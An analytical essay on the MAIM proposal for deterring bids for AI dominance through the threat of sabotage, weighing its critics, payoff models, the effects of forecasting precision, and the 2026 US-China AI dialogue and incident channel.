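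The proposal assumes that states can act on this fear. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that advanced AI projects are easy targets. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, most companies guard their secrets badly, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort that a company could otherwise spend getting ahead.

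If every government knows that rivals would sabotage its bid for dominance before it succeeded, such a bid looks like a waste of money that might also start a war. Each government therefore holds back. The threat is mutual because the United States and China can each damage the other's projects.

The response would start with covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. If the rival ignored these, the response would escalate to physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and then to hostilities that go beyond AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down.

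Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend ways to make the standoff safer:

- Governments would discuss their red lines and tie them to specific security interests.
- They would learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots for consumers.
- They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.
- They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
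- They would accept inspections and checks on where their AI chips are.

Leaving projects open to attack is a demanding requirement, because each country would be exposing one of its most valuable industries. It also conflicts with the aim of keeping AI away from terrorists. Better security at an AI company keeps out thieves, but also the foreign spies and saboteurs on whom MAIM depends.

Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to hold for some years, until governments can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. They expect governments to prefer a standoff in which they can watch and disrupt each other's projects over an all-out race. Inspections could eventually supplement spying and make an agreement to limit AI development enforceable, but governments would still threaten to disable projects that broke it.

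### A description or a recommendation?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the proposal blurs two claims: a forecast that governments will sabotage bids for superintelligence and so deter them, and advice that governments should build such a regime. The advice could be good even if no government yet follows it, or bad even if the forecast is right.

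*Superintelligence Strategy* described MAIM as the position the AI superpowers were already in. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents more cautiously expected it to "become the default regime" as nations became aware of the possibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that threats of sabotage may be the default, but expresses great uncertainty about how likely or stable such a regime would be. Patell and Guest note that writers on the subject differ greatly about how likely preventive conflict is.

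In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that shares the fear of superintelligence, questions the forecast. It asks why nobody had seen threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, if states already have such strong reasons to stop each other. The danger may still have seemed distant, or sabotage may have been happening in secret, though a state cannot be deterred by a threat it has not noticed.

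*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published sixteen months after the MAIM proposal, still calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap in American policy. It recommends threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences against states that steal American models or attack American AI infrastructure. The detailed strategy would stay largely secret, and the public version would be deliberately vaguer. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to carry out the sabotage that the United States would be threatening to punish.

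So MAIM is better read as a recommendation. The forecast may still come true, but a government relying on it today would be counting on a threat its rival may not have made.

### How does it differ from nuclear deterrence?

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAD, both sides may own the weapons and each threatens to retaliate if the other uses them, whereas under MAIM, states threaten to respond when a rival tries to build advanced AI.

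| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response has to do | Cause unbearable damage | Stop the project, or delay it badly |
| What has to stay intact | Each side's ability to retaliate | Each side's vulnerability to sabotage |
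| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states can move to deterrence that is easier to verify |

The fourth row makes the biggest practical difference. A nuclear power that hides its missiles in submarines makes itself safer and gives its rival less reason to strike first, but under MAIM, a state that protects its AI projects undermines the regime. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could launch a successful first strike. Other RAND researchers want the United States to protect its AI projects, which MAIM discourages, and Frelinger and Mueller put resilience at the centre of their strategy.

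Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM lacks four: a clear red line, clear warning, clear knowledge of who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the ability to respond would survive an attack, whether the response would work, and whether each side could keep control of its own technology.

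Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They offered the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid, and MAIM does not depend on retaliation. MAD has also worked even though its textbook assumptions never fully held. They think American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel.

A list of differences between MAIM and MAD cannot refute MAIM. But the comparison made MAIM sound stable, and without it the proposal needs other evidence of stability. Iran doesn't provide that evidence, because the threat of attack failed to make it give up enrichment, and a wider campaign followed the strikes of June 2025. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the United States and China followed the same course, MAIM would lead to the war it is supposed to prevent.

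### What a state would have to know

To use the threat well, a government has to know three things. It has to know which project is dangerous, although that project may share buildings, chips and staff with ordinary commercial work. It has to know how close the project is to success, because an early attack risks a needless war and a late one may be useless. After an attack, it has to know whether the sabotage worked, although the victim has reasons to mislead it whether the attack succeeded or failed. If it misjudges the result, it may escalate unnecessarily or relax while the project recovers.

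Each of these requirements lowers the chance that sabotage will succeed. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of finding the right project, a 70% chance of judging the time correctly if it does, and a 70% chance of stopping the project if it gets both right. A rival that knew these figures would expect sabotage to stop it only 39% of the time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that governments could improve their ability to monitor and sabotage projects. The rival can also work to weaken both abilities.

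### Drawing a red line

Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion, and it could set off an intelligence explosion.

MIRI objects that this is the last possible moment to respond. A company could use the same AI systems for ordinary programming one day and for automated AI research the next. If the research produced a decisive weapon within days or weeks, a rival would have no time to notice and act.

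Drawing the line earlier has problems too. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and a ban on one would also restrict the other. Developers often can't predict how capable their next model will be, and they can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools. A state could also approach the line in steps so small that none seemed worth a war.

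In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also say a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive it must be, and no rival has tried to find out. Courts likewise enforce laws that use words such as "reasonable". Governments could clarify their limits in regular talks, and if talks failed, early sabotage would show that a rival had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a line drawn at "AGI" would mean too little to deter anyone.

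Vague threats can deter, but the threat in the cyberattack example is vague only about how much damage is too much. Everyone would know if the power had gone out, while a government may not be able to detect a recursion at all. Even Anthropic had to rely on its own models' ratings to estimate how much of its research Claude led. A foreign government would have to decide what share it would tolerate and then find out the actual share from outside the company.

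MIRI also says the plan is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to respond to AI work it can't see, and it may not be able to see that work without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on espionage first and add inspections later. Espionage could solve the problem for now because security at most AI companies is so poor, but it would stop working if the companies fixed their security, which they have good commercial reasons to do.

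MIRI's argument is stronger. A recursion that takes months might be visible enough for MAIM to work, but the proposal offers no reliable way to detect a shorter one.

### Would sabotage cost a rival enough?

Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its plan will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that it will lose something else even if the plan succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. Strategists often consider denial the more stable of the two, but the sabotage has to be very reliable.

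MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a rival's AI project. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Attacks on hardware would probably miss much of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept going, though more slowly.

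Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, made a related objection. A state loses its project whether it stops to avoid sabotage or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

An example shows when this objection holds. Suppose a state that wins the race gains 100, and a state that suffers successful sabotage gains nothing. The table gives the chance of successful sabotage above which a state would rather hold back than race. In the last column, the rival also threatens a punishment that would take 30 from the racing state whether or not its project survived.

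| Gain from winning the race | Gain from holding back | Sabotage alone has to work | With a punishment of 30, it has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Always | More than 70% of the time |
| 100 | 20 | More than 80% of the time | More than 50% of the time |
| 1,000 | 20 | More than 98% of the time | More than 95% of the time |

The first row shows the RAND objection. If holding back is worth no more to a state than being sabotaged, the threat deters it only if sabotage is certain. The second row shows the case most favorable to MAIM, in which a state that avoids the most dangerous research can keep developing useful AI. Distinguishing dangerous projects from acceptable ones is therefore central to the proposal, because otherwise a state gains little by complying.

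The example allows only one attempt, but a state whose project was sabotaged could rebuild and try again. If sabotage stopped each attempt 80% of the time, a state that made five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If its rivals aimed their threats at the riskiest methods, it might choose safer ones. If it carried on anyway, its rivals would know what it wanted and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that any state would in practice pursue dominance whatever the consequences once it foresaw such a response.

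This is a good argument for a more modest MAIM, which slows a race and steers it away from the worst methods. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But if sabotage only causes delays, deterrence must depend more on punishment, as MIRI warns. In the second row of the table, the threat of punishment cuts the required success rate from 80% to 50%, but punishment is also the part of the threat most likely to start a war.

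MIRI concedes in MAIM's favour that leaders often dislike gambling with huge investments, so they might hold back even when the average payoff favours racing. But leaders who think that losing the race means subjugation might take risks they would normally refuse.

### Hidden projects and anonymous sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney worry that a state could hide its most advanced work by putting it in underground data centres or spreading it across many sites. Even if a rival could see the work, it might misjudge how dangerous the resulting AI was.

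They also argue that victims may not know who attacked them, because an advanced AI system could imitate another country's hackers. A commenter on their article who defended MAIM pointed out that it is about attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI systems, and that the source of a missile strike would be easy to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because a state that expects someone to ruin its project has a reason not to start it.

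That is correct, but it conflicts with another of their replies, in which they expect early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage is a poor warning because the victim may blame a software fault or the wrong country, and may never connect the damage with its research. A government on the lower rungs of the ladder can therefore hardly hide its role and also send a clear message.

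The reader who defended MAIM also suggested that a state could deal with hidden projects by threatening to attack any large underground data centre while the rival was still building it. Construction is in one respect a better red line than a recursion, because it is slow and satellites have some chance of detecting it. But the state would be threatening war over a building, perhaps years before anyone used it to train a dangerous model.

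*Against racing to AGI* describes a scenario in which AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, leaving only the threat of missile strikes. The standoff would then be dangerously unstable, because rivals would no longer have milder steps that gave them chances to back down before a strike.

### Missed signs and false alarms

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage it. Or it might miss a new kind of model until China had an unbeatable lead.

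Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. First, chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but progress may come from new algorithms or better use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Second, a breakthrough could happen faster than an agency can confirm it. Third, research is spread over many companies and sites, including at least a dozen American laboratories. Fourth, spying can make the rivalry worse, because an agent who can watch a rival's research can often steal it too.

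False alarms could easily outnumber real ones, because most large AI projects are not bids for dominance. Suppose a rival has 20 large projects, one of which is dangerous, and an intelligence agency has a 90% chance of flagging that one and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others. On average, the agency will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in three will be real.

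Arnold also fears a spiral in which each government expects an attack and tries to strike first. Such an attack would be preemptive in Gray's sense, unlike the sabotage that MAIM threatens.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They deny that this is a fault of MAIM, because governments would fear superintelligence, and might attack on bad information, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. For example, they argue that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

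They are partly right, because MAIM did not create the fear, and its talks and inspections could prevent some false alarms. But it also encourages governments to prepare sabotage, leave their data centres exposed and treat some kinds of research as a provocation. A false alarm is more likely to end in an attack when the plans are ready and the target is vulnerable. A government can threaten sabotage this year, while reliable inspections may take several years to develop and negotiate. Until then, MAIM would make false alarms more dangerous and do little to prevent them.

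### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In his later essay, Mazarr repeats the doubts that he, Rehman and Mueller raised about whether a state would act. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it, so the threat could stop working just when it was most needed. Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

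The hundreds of targets may overstate the difficulty. An attacker could delay one project without destroying a whole industry, and today's largest training runs depend on relatively few sites. But the victim could move the project to its surviving chips, so causing more than a short delay would require hitting many more targets.

Wildeford and Delaney think a rival could deter the sabotage itself. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might reasonably prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war.

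Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes will change as security officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They argue that a bid for total dominance would be the real aggression and sabotage would be self-defence, even though attacking a data centre seems outrageous today and training a model seems normal. They add that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little encouragement, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are already their job.

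None of this addresses the fear of retaliation, which can stop a state from launching an attack it thinks is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja use the American nuclear threat to show that a vague red line can deter. But if that threat deters China from attacking the American power grid, it may well also deter China from attacking American data centres, which would make China's half of MAIM much less credible. The threat of small, deniable sabotage remains credible because it carries less risk, but such sabotage is also the least likely to stop a project.

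### Can restraint be stable?

Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A common objection to MAIM is that it has no such equilibrium because the prize is too large. If superintelligence could bring almost unlimited wealth and power, a small chance of getting it would be worth enduring any amount of sabotage.

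The third row of the earlier table illustrates this objection. When the prize rises from 100 to 1,000, sabotage has to work more than 98% of the time instead of 80%, and with an infinite prize even a 99.9% success rate would not be enough. But an infinite prize is unrealistic, since it would justify risking the whole country on any scheme with the slightest chance of success, and governments don't behave like that. The builder might also lose control of the AI, which makes the prize worth less. With a finite prize, restraint can be an equilibrium if sabotage is reliable enough and each side would rather carry it out than let the other win. MAIM's problem is that sabotage may not be able to reach the required reliability.

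*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two standoffs more formally. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the cost of making the attempt. The strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. This threshold rises with D, so each side has more reason to wait when a nuclear war would be worse. With π at 0.5 and I at 10, the gain has to exceed 120 if D is 100, and 1,020 if D is 1,000.

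In the paper's model of the AGI race, D has no effect on a state's decision. Its rival will go ahead anyway, so holding back doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, and fear of catastrophe gives the state no reason to wait. This is a weakness in MAIM's starting point, because fear of losing control of AI may persuade a government to stop its rival but not necessarily to stop itself. MAIM therefore relies on sabotage as a penalty that a state can avoid by holding back. The model shows how much MAIM would depend on that penalty, though it doesn't prove that MAIM must fail.

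### Does China see the same danger?

MAIM needs the United States and China to recognise roughly the same danger. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. But Mazarr writes that, according to most accounts of official thinking in China, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and in which China's open models could win it lasting influence abroad.

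Both descriptions could be accurate, because an analyst can study American AI closely and still conclude that the United States is not about to gain a decisive lead. But a government that thinks this has little reason to threaten sabotage, so China may not currently be making the threat that MAIM requires from it. Hu Xijin's unofficial response to the CNAS report showed no sign that he sees mutual sabotage as stabilizing, though he was responding to talk of bombing rather than to MAIM's less drastic measures.

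Mazarr thinks the Chinese view is closer to the truth, and that MAIM is designed for a world unlikely to exist. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and new weapons would still need factories, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. If he is right, MAIM would address a problem that never arises and add the risk of war over ordinary progress.

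But Mazarr's gradual transition is also a forecast. Rendall and colleagues find it very hard to predict how AGI and superintelligence will affect international relations, because both the technology and societies' response to it are uncertain. Mazarr accepts that crossing a single, profound threshold could change both governments' minds. MAIM would then have a purpose, but the two governments would have to agree on red lines and inspections while one was already pulling ahead.

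## Would more precise forecasts steady or unsettle a standoff built on sabotage?

Many objections to MAIM rest on governments not knowing which AI projects are dangerous or how close they are to success. If two rival governments did know, and each could forecast to within a few months when the other would reach superintelligence and how far ahead it would then be, they would make fewer mistakes. But the losing side would also know how long it had left to attack.

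### How precision could steady the standoff

Better forecasts would reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, a rival had 20 large projects, one of them dangerous, and about one alarm in three was real. If the agency's chance of flagging the dangerous project rose from 90% to 95%, and its chance of flagging each harmless one fell from 10% to 1%, about five alarms in six would be real.

A government could also tie its threat to a point that both sides would recognise, such as an amount of automated research that both expect to produce a lead of more than a year. The rival would then know what it could safely do and what it couldn't, which matters because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Patell and Guest, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, note that deterrence needs a credible threat if the other side goes ahead and credible restraint if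 it doesn't.

Knowing when a rival would take the lead in AI would help negotiators choose which measures to negotiate. Chips with built-in limits on their use could help enforce a deal, but they might take several years to develop. Governments could start work on them if they had five years, but with only one year they would need cruder measures, such as a temporary halt to the largest training runs.

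Precise forecasts would also make a secret dash for superintelligence less attractive, because a rival would notice sooner if a programme departed from its expected path. For example, a year-long dash would stay secret 54% of the time if a foreign agency had a 5% chance of noticing it each month, but only 7% of the time if the monthly chance were 20%.

Published work supports some of these claims. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, and Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States to have the "maximum possible knowledge" of AI programmes in China and elsewhere. The benefits for negotiators and the effect on secret dashes are inferences that no war game has tested.

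### How precision could unsettle it

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left. A precise forecast would turn that time into a deadline that the leader could also see. The leader would then have reason to disperse its data centres, protect them better or hide its best work before the most dangerous months arrived.

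These precautions against sabotage would leave the trailing state less time to attack. Suppose both governments expect the leader to reach superintelligence in three years, and the leader needs 18 months to protect its programme. If the leader starts at once, the trailing state has 18 months to attack instead of 36. The trailing state may also find it hard to tell protection against sabotage from preparation for a final push to superintelligence.

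Hiding data centers would also make the forecasts less reliable. Epoch AI could estimate the computing power at Horinger from photographs of its cooling units, but that method requires a visible site. A government that lost sight of a rival just before the forecast date might be more frightened than one that had never had a clear view, because it would know that the rival was close to a lead and had chosen to hide.

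The leader might even attack first. Suppose it values finishing its programme at 100, and a rival's attack would destroy the programme and do another 80 of damage. The leader would lose 40 by attacking first. If attacking first would save the programme, the leader should do it once it thinks a rival's attack is more than 22% likely. But if the resulting war would wreck the programme anyway, it would lose 140 by attacking first, and the threshold rises to 78%.

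The higher threshold seems more realistic for the United States and China. Mazarr doubts that either could hit enough of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons, and the leading country would find it at least as hard to destroy all of its rival's means of retaliating. A leading country that expects to win also benefits from peace until it does, so it is more likely to hide and protect its programme than to attack, although this too is an inference.

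### Clear winner or close race?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is least likely to cause a war when each side thinks it could still win. That depends on whether leaders want to win or only fear losing. Suppose that finishing first by any margin would bring dominance. A state would lose 100 points if its rival became dominant, and 30 if it attacked, which would end the race for both. Leaders who would also gain 100 points by winning should wait if their chance of finishing first is above 35%, but leaders who see no gain in winning should wait only if that chance is above 70%.

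The table applies these thresholds to the earlier example, in which forecasters expect the United States to reach AGI six months before China.

| Error in each forecast date | China's chance of finishing first | Who has reason to attack if leaders also want to win | Who has reason to attack if leaders only fear losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 43% | Neither | Both |
| 12 months | 36% | Neither | Both |
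| 6 months | 24% | China | China |
| 3 months | 8% | China | China |

When forecasts are vague, either both the United States and China have a reason to attack or neither does. As forecasts improve, the United States, which is ahead, loses its reason to attack, and only China has one. If only a lead of more than a year would be decisive, better forecasts also weaken China's reason to attack, because they make an American lead that large look less likely.

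It also matters whether both sides have the forecast.

| What the forecast shows | Who has it | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | Both sides | The trailing side has a deadline, and the leader knows it | Published theory from Fearon and from Patell and Guest; the race to protect the programme is inference |
| Clear winner | Trailing side | A surprise attack is more likely | Inference from Fearon's theory |
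| Clear winner | Leading side | Calm at first, with a risk of panic if the other side finds out | Inference, with some support from the first Soviet bomb |
| Close race | Both sides | The best chance of a deal, unless a tiny lead would be decisive | Published argument by Katzke and Futerman; the exception is inference |
| Close race | One side | The other side may attack out of needless fear | Fearon's theory of private information, applied by inference |

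Foreseeing a clear winner helps both sides negotiate, because they know what a settlement has to achieve and the leader can see that it must offer something. But the commitment problem remains, because the leader will soon be able to break its word, and the trailing side may not want to spend its last safe months in talks.

If only the trailing side has a forecast of the leader's coming advantage, the leader sees no danger of sabotage, so it offers no concessions and leaves its programme exposed. The trailing side could reveal its forecast in the hope of a better offer, but it has a strong reason to keep quiet because this would also warn the leader to protect itself.

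If only the leading side knows it is winning, it has a reason to keep quiet. American leaders stayed calm before the first Soviet nuclear test partly because they thought they had years left. They learned otherwise only after the Soviet Union had the bomb, when it was too late for an attack to stop it from getting one. A government that discovered a rival's AI lead a few months before that lead became decisive might still have time to attack but little time to check the evidence.

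A shared forecast of a close race suits MAIM best. Both programmes have something to lose, equal limits seem fair, and neither side expects to be much stronger soon. Root finds that cooperation becomes easier if both sides also fear losing control of AI. But a small secret effort could decide a close race, so each side would still need to watch for secret work by the other.

If only one side knows the race is close, it should want to reassure the other. Just saying so won't work, because a state that was far ahead would say the same thing. It would have to show evidence about its AI programme, and that evidence could also help an attacker.

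### Making a promise believable

Suppose the forecast shows a clear American lead, and American leaders want to persuade China not to attack. Patell and Guest study promises not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. Besides the risk that AI will make today's penalties trivial, they warn that American aims may change, because new leaders take office or the old ones behave differently once dominance is within reach.

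In these models, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. American leaders send a signal, such as a public promise, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival.

Suppose an aggressive government has promised not to trample its rival but would gain 50 by doing so. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 60, it keeps the promise. If the penalty is only 40, it waits until it has the advantage and then breaks the promise. So when the penalty exceeds the gain, the rival can rely on the promise without knowing whether the government is aggressive.

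Spending money up front does not show that a government will be restrained, though costly gestures often show sincerity in other settings. An aggressive government gains more from avoiding an attack, so it will pay at least as much as a restrained one. Once it has paid, it has as much reason to act aggressively as before. Only a penalty that depends on what it does later can change its behaviour.

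Reputational damage is one deterrent to breaking a promise, but it is probably too weak on its own. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have little power to punish a state with a decisive advantage.

If a restrained government could later turn aggressive, its rival should attack when the chance of that is greater than c/V, where c is what the rival loses by attacking and V is what it loses by being dominated. If c is 30 and V is 100, the rival can tolerate a chance of up to 30%.

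That calculation treats the American advantage as certain. If the rival gives the advantage a 50% chance, it can tolerate a 60% chance that the government turns aggressive. If it gives the advantage a 30% chance or less, it needs no reassurance. A better forecast that replaced the 50% with near certainty could therefore mean that a promise that had been good enough no longer is, even if American leaders had done nothing to weaken it. Patell and Guest argue more generally that doubt helps reassurance, and the figures here extend their formula by one step.

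The proposed practical measures start with steady diplomacy, through which American officials could also learn whether a rival was considering an attack. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their systems should behave. Congress could gain more control over first strikes and secret weapons programmes, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Together these measures might be enough, though none would be on its own.

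More drastic measures would create material penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Engineers might design weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. An automatic system could cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such measures today.

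A forecast of what the lead would be worth could help negotiators set the penalty for breaking an agreement. If the penalty were too low, an aggressive government would still have a reason to break its word. Some reassurances could also reveal a forecast. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that American officials expected to have such weapons soon. Patell and Guest judge that this risk is probably smaller than the benefit, because the rules would be weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

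### Proof that exposes a target

To check an American promise built into AI systems, a rival would have to confirm that the powerful systems it knew about could not or would not help break that promise, and that no other powerful systems existed. Patell and Guest point out that ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. But that tracking would also show the rival which sites to target.

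Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off in monitoring, which has to show that a state is keeping its promise without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. They find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. Iraq had good reason to fear United Nations inspections. American intelligence used them to spy on Iraq's security services, and American and British forces bombed some of those services' sites in December 1998.

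The trade-off can block a deal. Suppose a deal to limit AI would be worth 10 to a state, but inspectors would have to see 60% of its programme to deter cheating. Each tenth of the programme they saw would add 2 percentage points to the chance of an attack, in which the state would lose 100. The expected loss from inspection would then be 12, and the state would refuse. If each tenth added only 1 point, the expected loss would be 6 and the state could accept.

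Precise forecasts can create the same problem without any inspectors, because much of the evidence that shows how soon a rival will finish also shows what its programme depends on. A forecast based on tests of released models would reveal less than one based on the location and power supply of every data centre, but it would miss any better models that companies had not released.

Ordinary talks can raise similar suspicions. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former officials argue that talks on AI safety would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may be a good way to win support in Washington for the talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send careful negotiators.

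Openness becomes safer when a programme is hard to disable. During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite but could not destroy the missiles hidden in submarines. A country that could continue its AI work after losing several data centres might likewise let inspectors see more of them. Its rival would want some assurance that the backup sites were not hiding a secret project, so the trade-off between openness and security would remain.

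### Openness, restraint or resilience?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend leaving AI programmes open to sabotage, while Mazarr's essay proposes nearly the reverse. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI, and make its society and data centres more resilient. An attacker would then expect the targeted programme to survive and the victim to retaliate. Mazarr calls the result Resilient Equilibrium.

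He doesn't expect the promises alone to overcome the lack of trust. They are meant to give both sides a basis for further agreements, perhaps starting with dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. These promises seem more achievable than one about how a state would use total dominance, because a state can start keeping them now and its rival can watch how it behaves.

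Mazarr's plan has an internal conflict, however, because hiding and dispersing data centres makes them harder to attack but also makes it harder for the other side to see that nobody is seeking dominance. Extra capacity and stronger defences at known sites would harm forecasts less than secret sites would.

The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, which also relies on resilience, draws on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Its defences against AI-enabled weapons also give a country that is behind less to fear. If they cut the harm of a rival's dominance from 100 to 50, a state that would lose 30 by attacking has reason to attack only if the chance of dominance exceeds 60%, instead of 30%. The defences have the same effect whether the lead arrives in 2028 or 2035, provided the country builds them in time.

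| Response | If forecasts are precise and right | If forecasts are precise but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Openness under MAIM | Helps in a close race; gives the trailing side a deadline and an exposed target if there is a clear winner | A mistaken attack is easier to carry out |
| Patell and Guest's promises | Hardest to believe if a decisive lead is certain, though negotiators can judge the penalty better | The penalty may be too small, or the promise unnecessary |
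| Mazarr's mutual restraint | Works well if progress is gradual; promises come under strain if one side is about to leap ahead | Promises and resilience limit the damage, but bad intelligence could undermine both sides' trust |
| Frelinger and Mueller's resilience | Still works if defences are ready before the deadline | Still works, unless a late forecast delays the defences |

The table's entries are inferences from how each proposal works, since nobody has compared the proposals under different forecasts. Resilience depends least on predicting the date correctly. But it doesn't guarantee that a trailing state will find the peace after a rival's success acceptable, so a government would also need some form of restraint or bargaining.

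A government also can't know in advance whether its precise forecast is right, so it would be risky to choose a response that works only with good forecasts. MAIM is the riskiest in this way because it deliberately leaves the target exposed.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, so far mostly about accidents and testing. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides left chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US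 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump prefers that term for all AI. The Chinese text calls them the AI Dialogue. The difference doesn't matter in a general discussion, but a red line drawn at "superintelligence" would be dangerously vague if one government used the word for any chatbot.

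A recent near miss shows why a channel could be useful. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026; roughly, "What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan recounts a CNN report about American special forces. In the spring, an intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had gathered to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the intelligence report. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson claimed not to know about the incident. Wang links the incident to the channel because CNN published its report just before the New York talks, but neither government has confirmed a connection.

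Bessent wants the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report of his speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Common tests could also help with forecasts, because if both governments trusted them, they could at least agree on the gap between released models.

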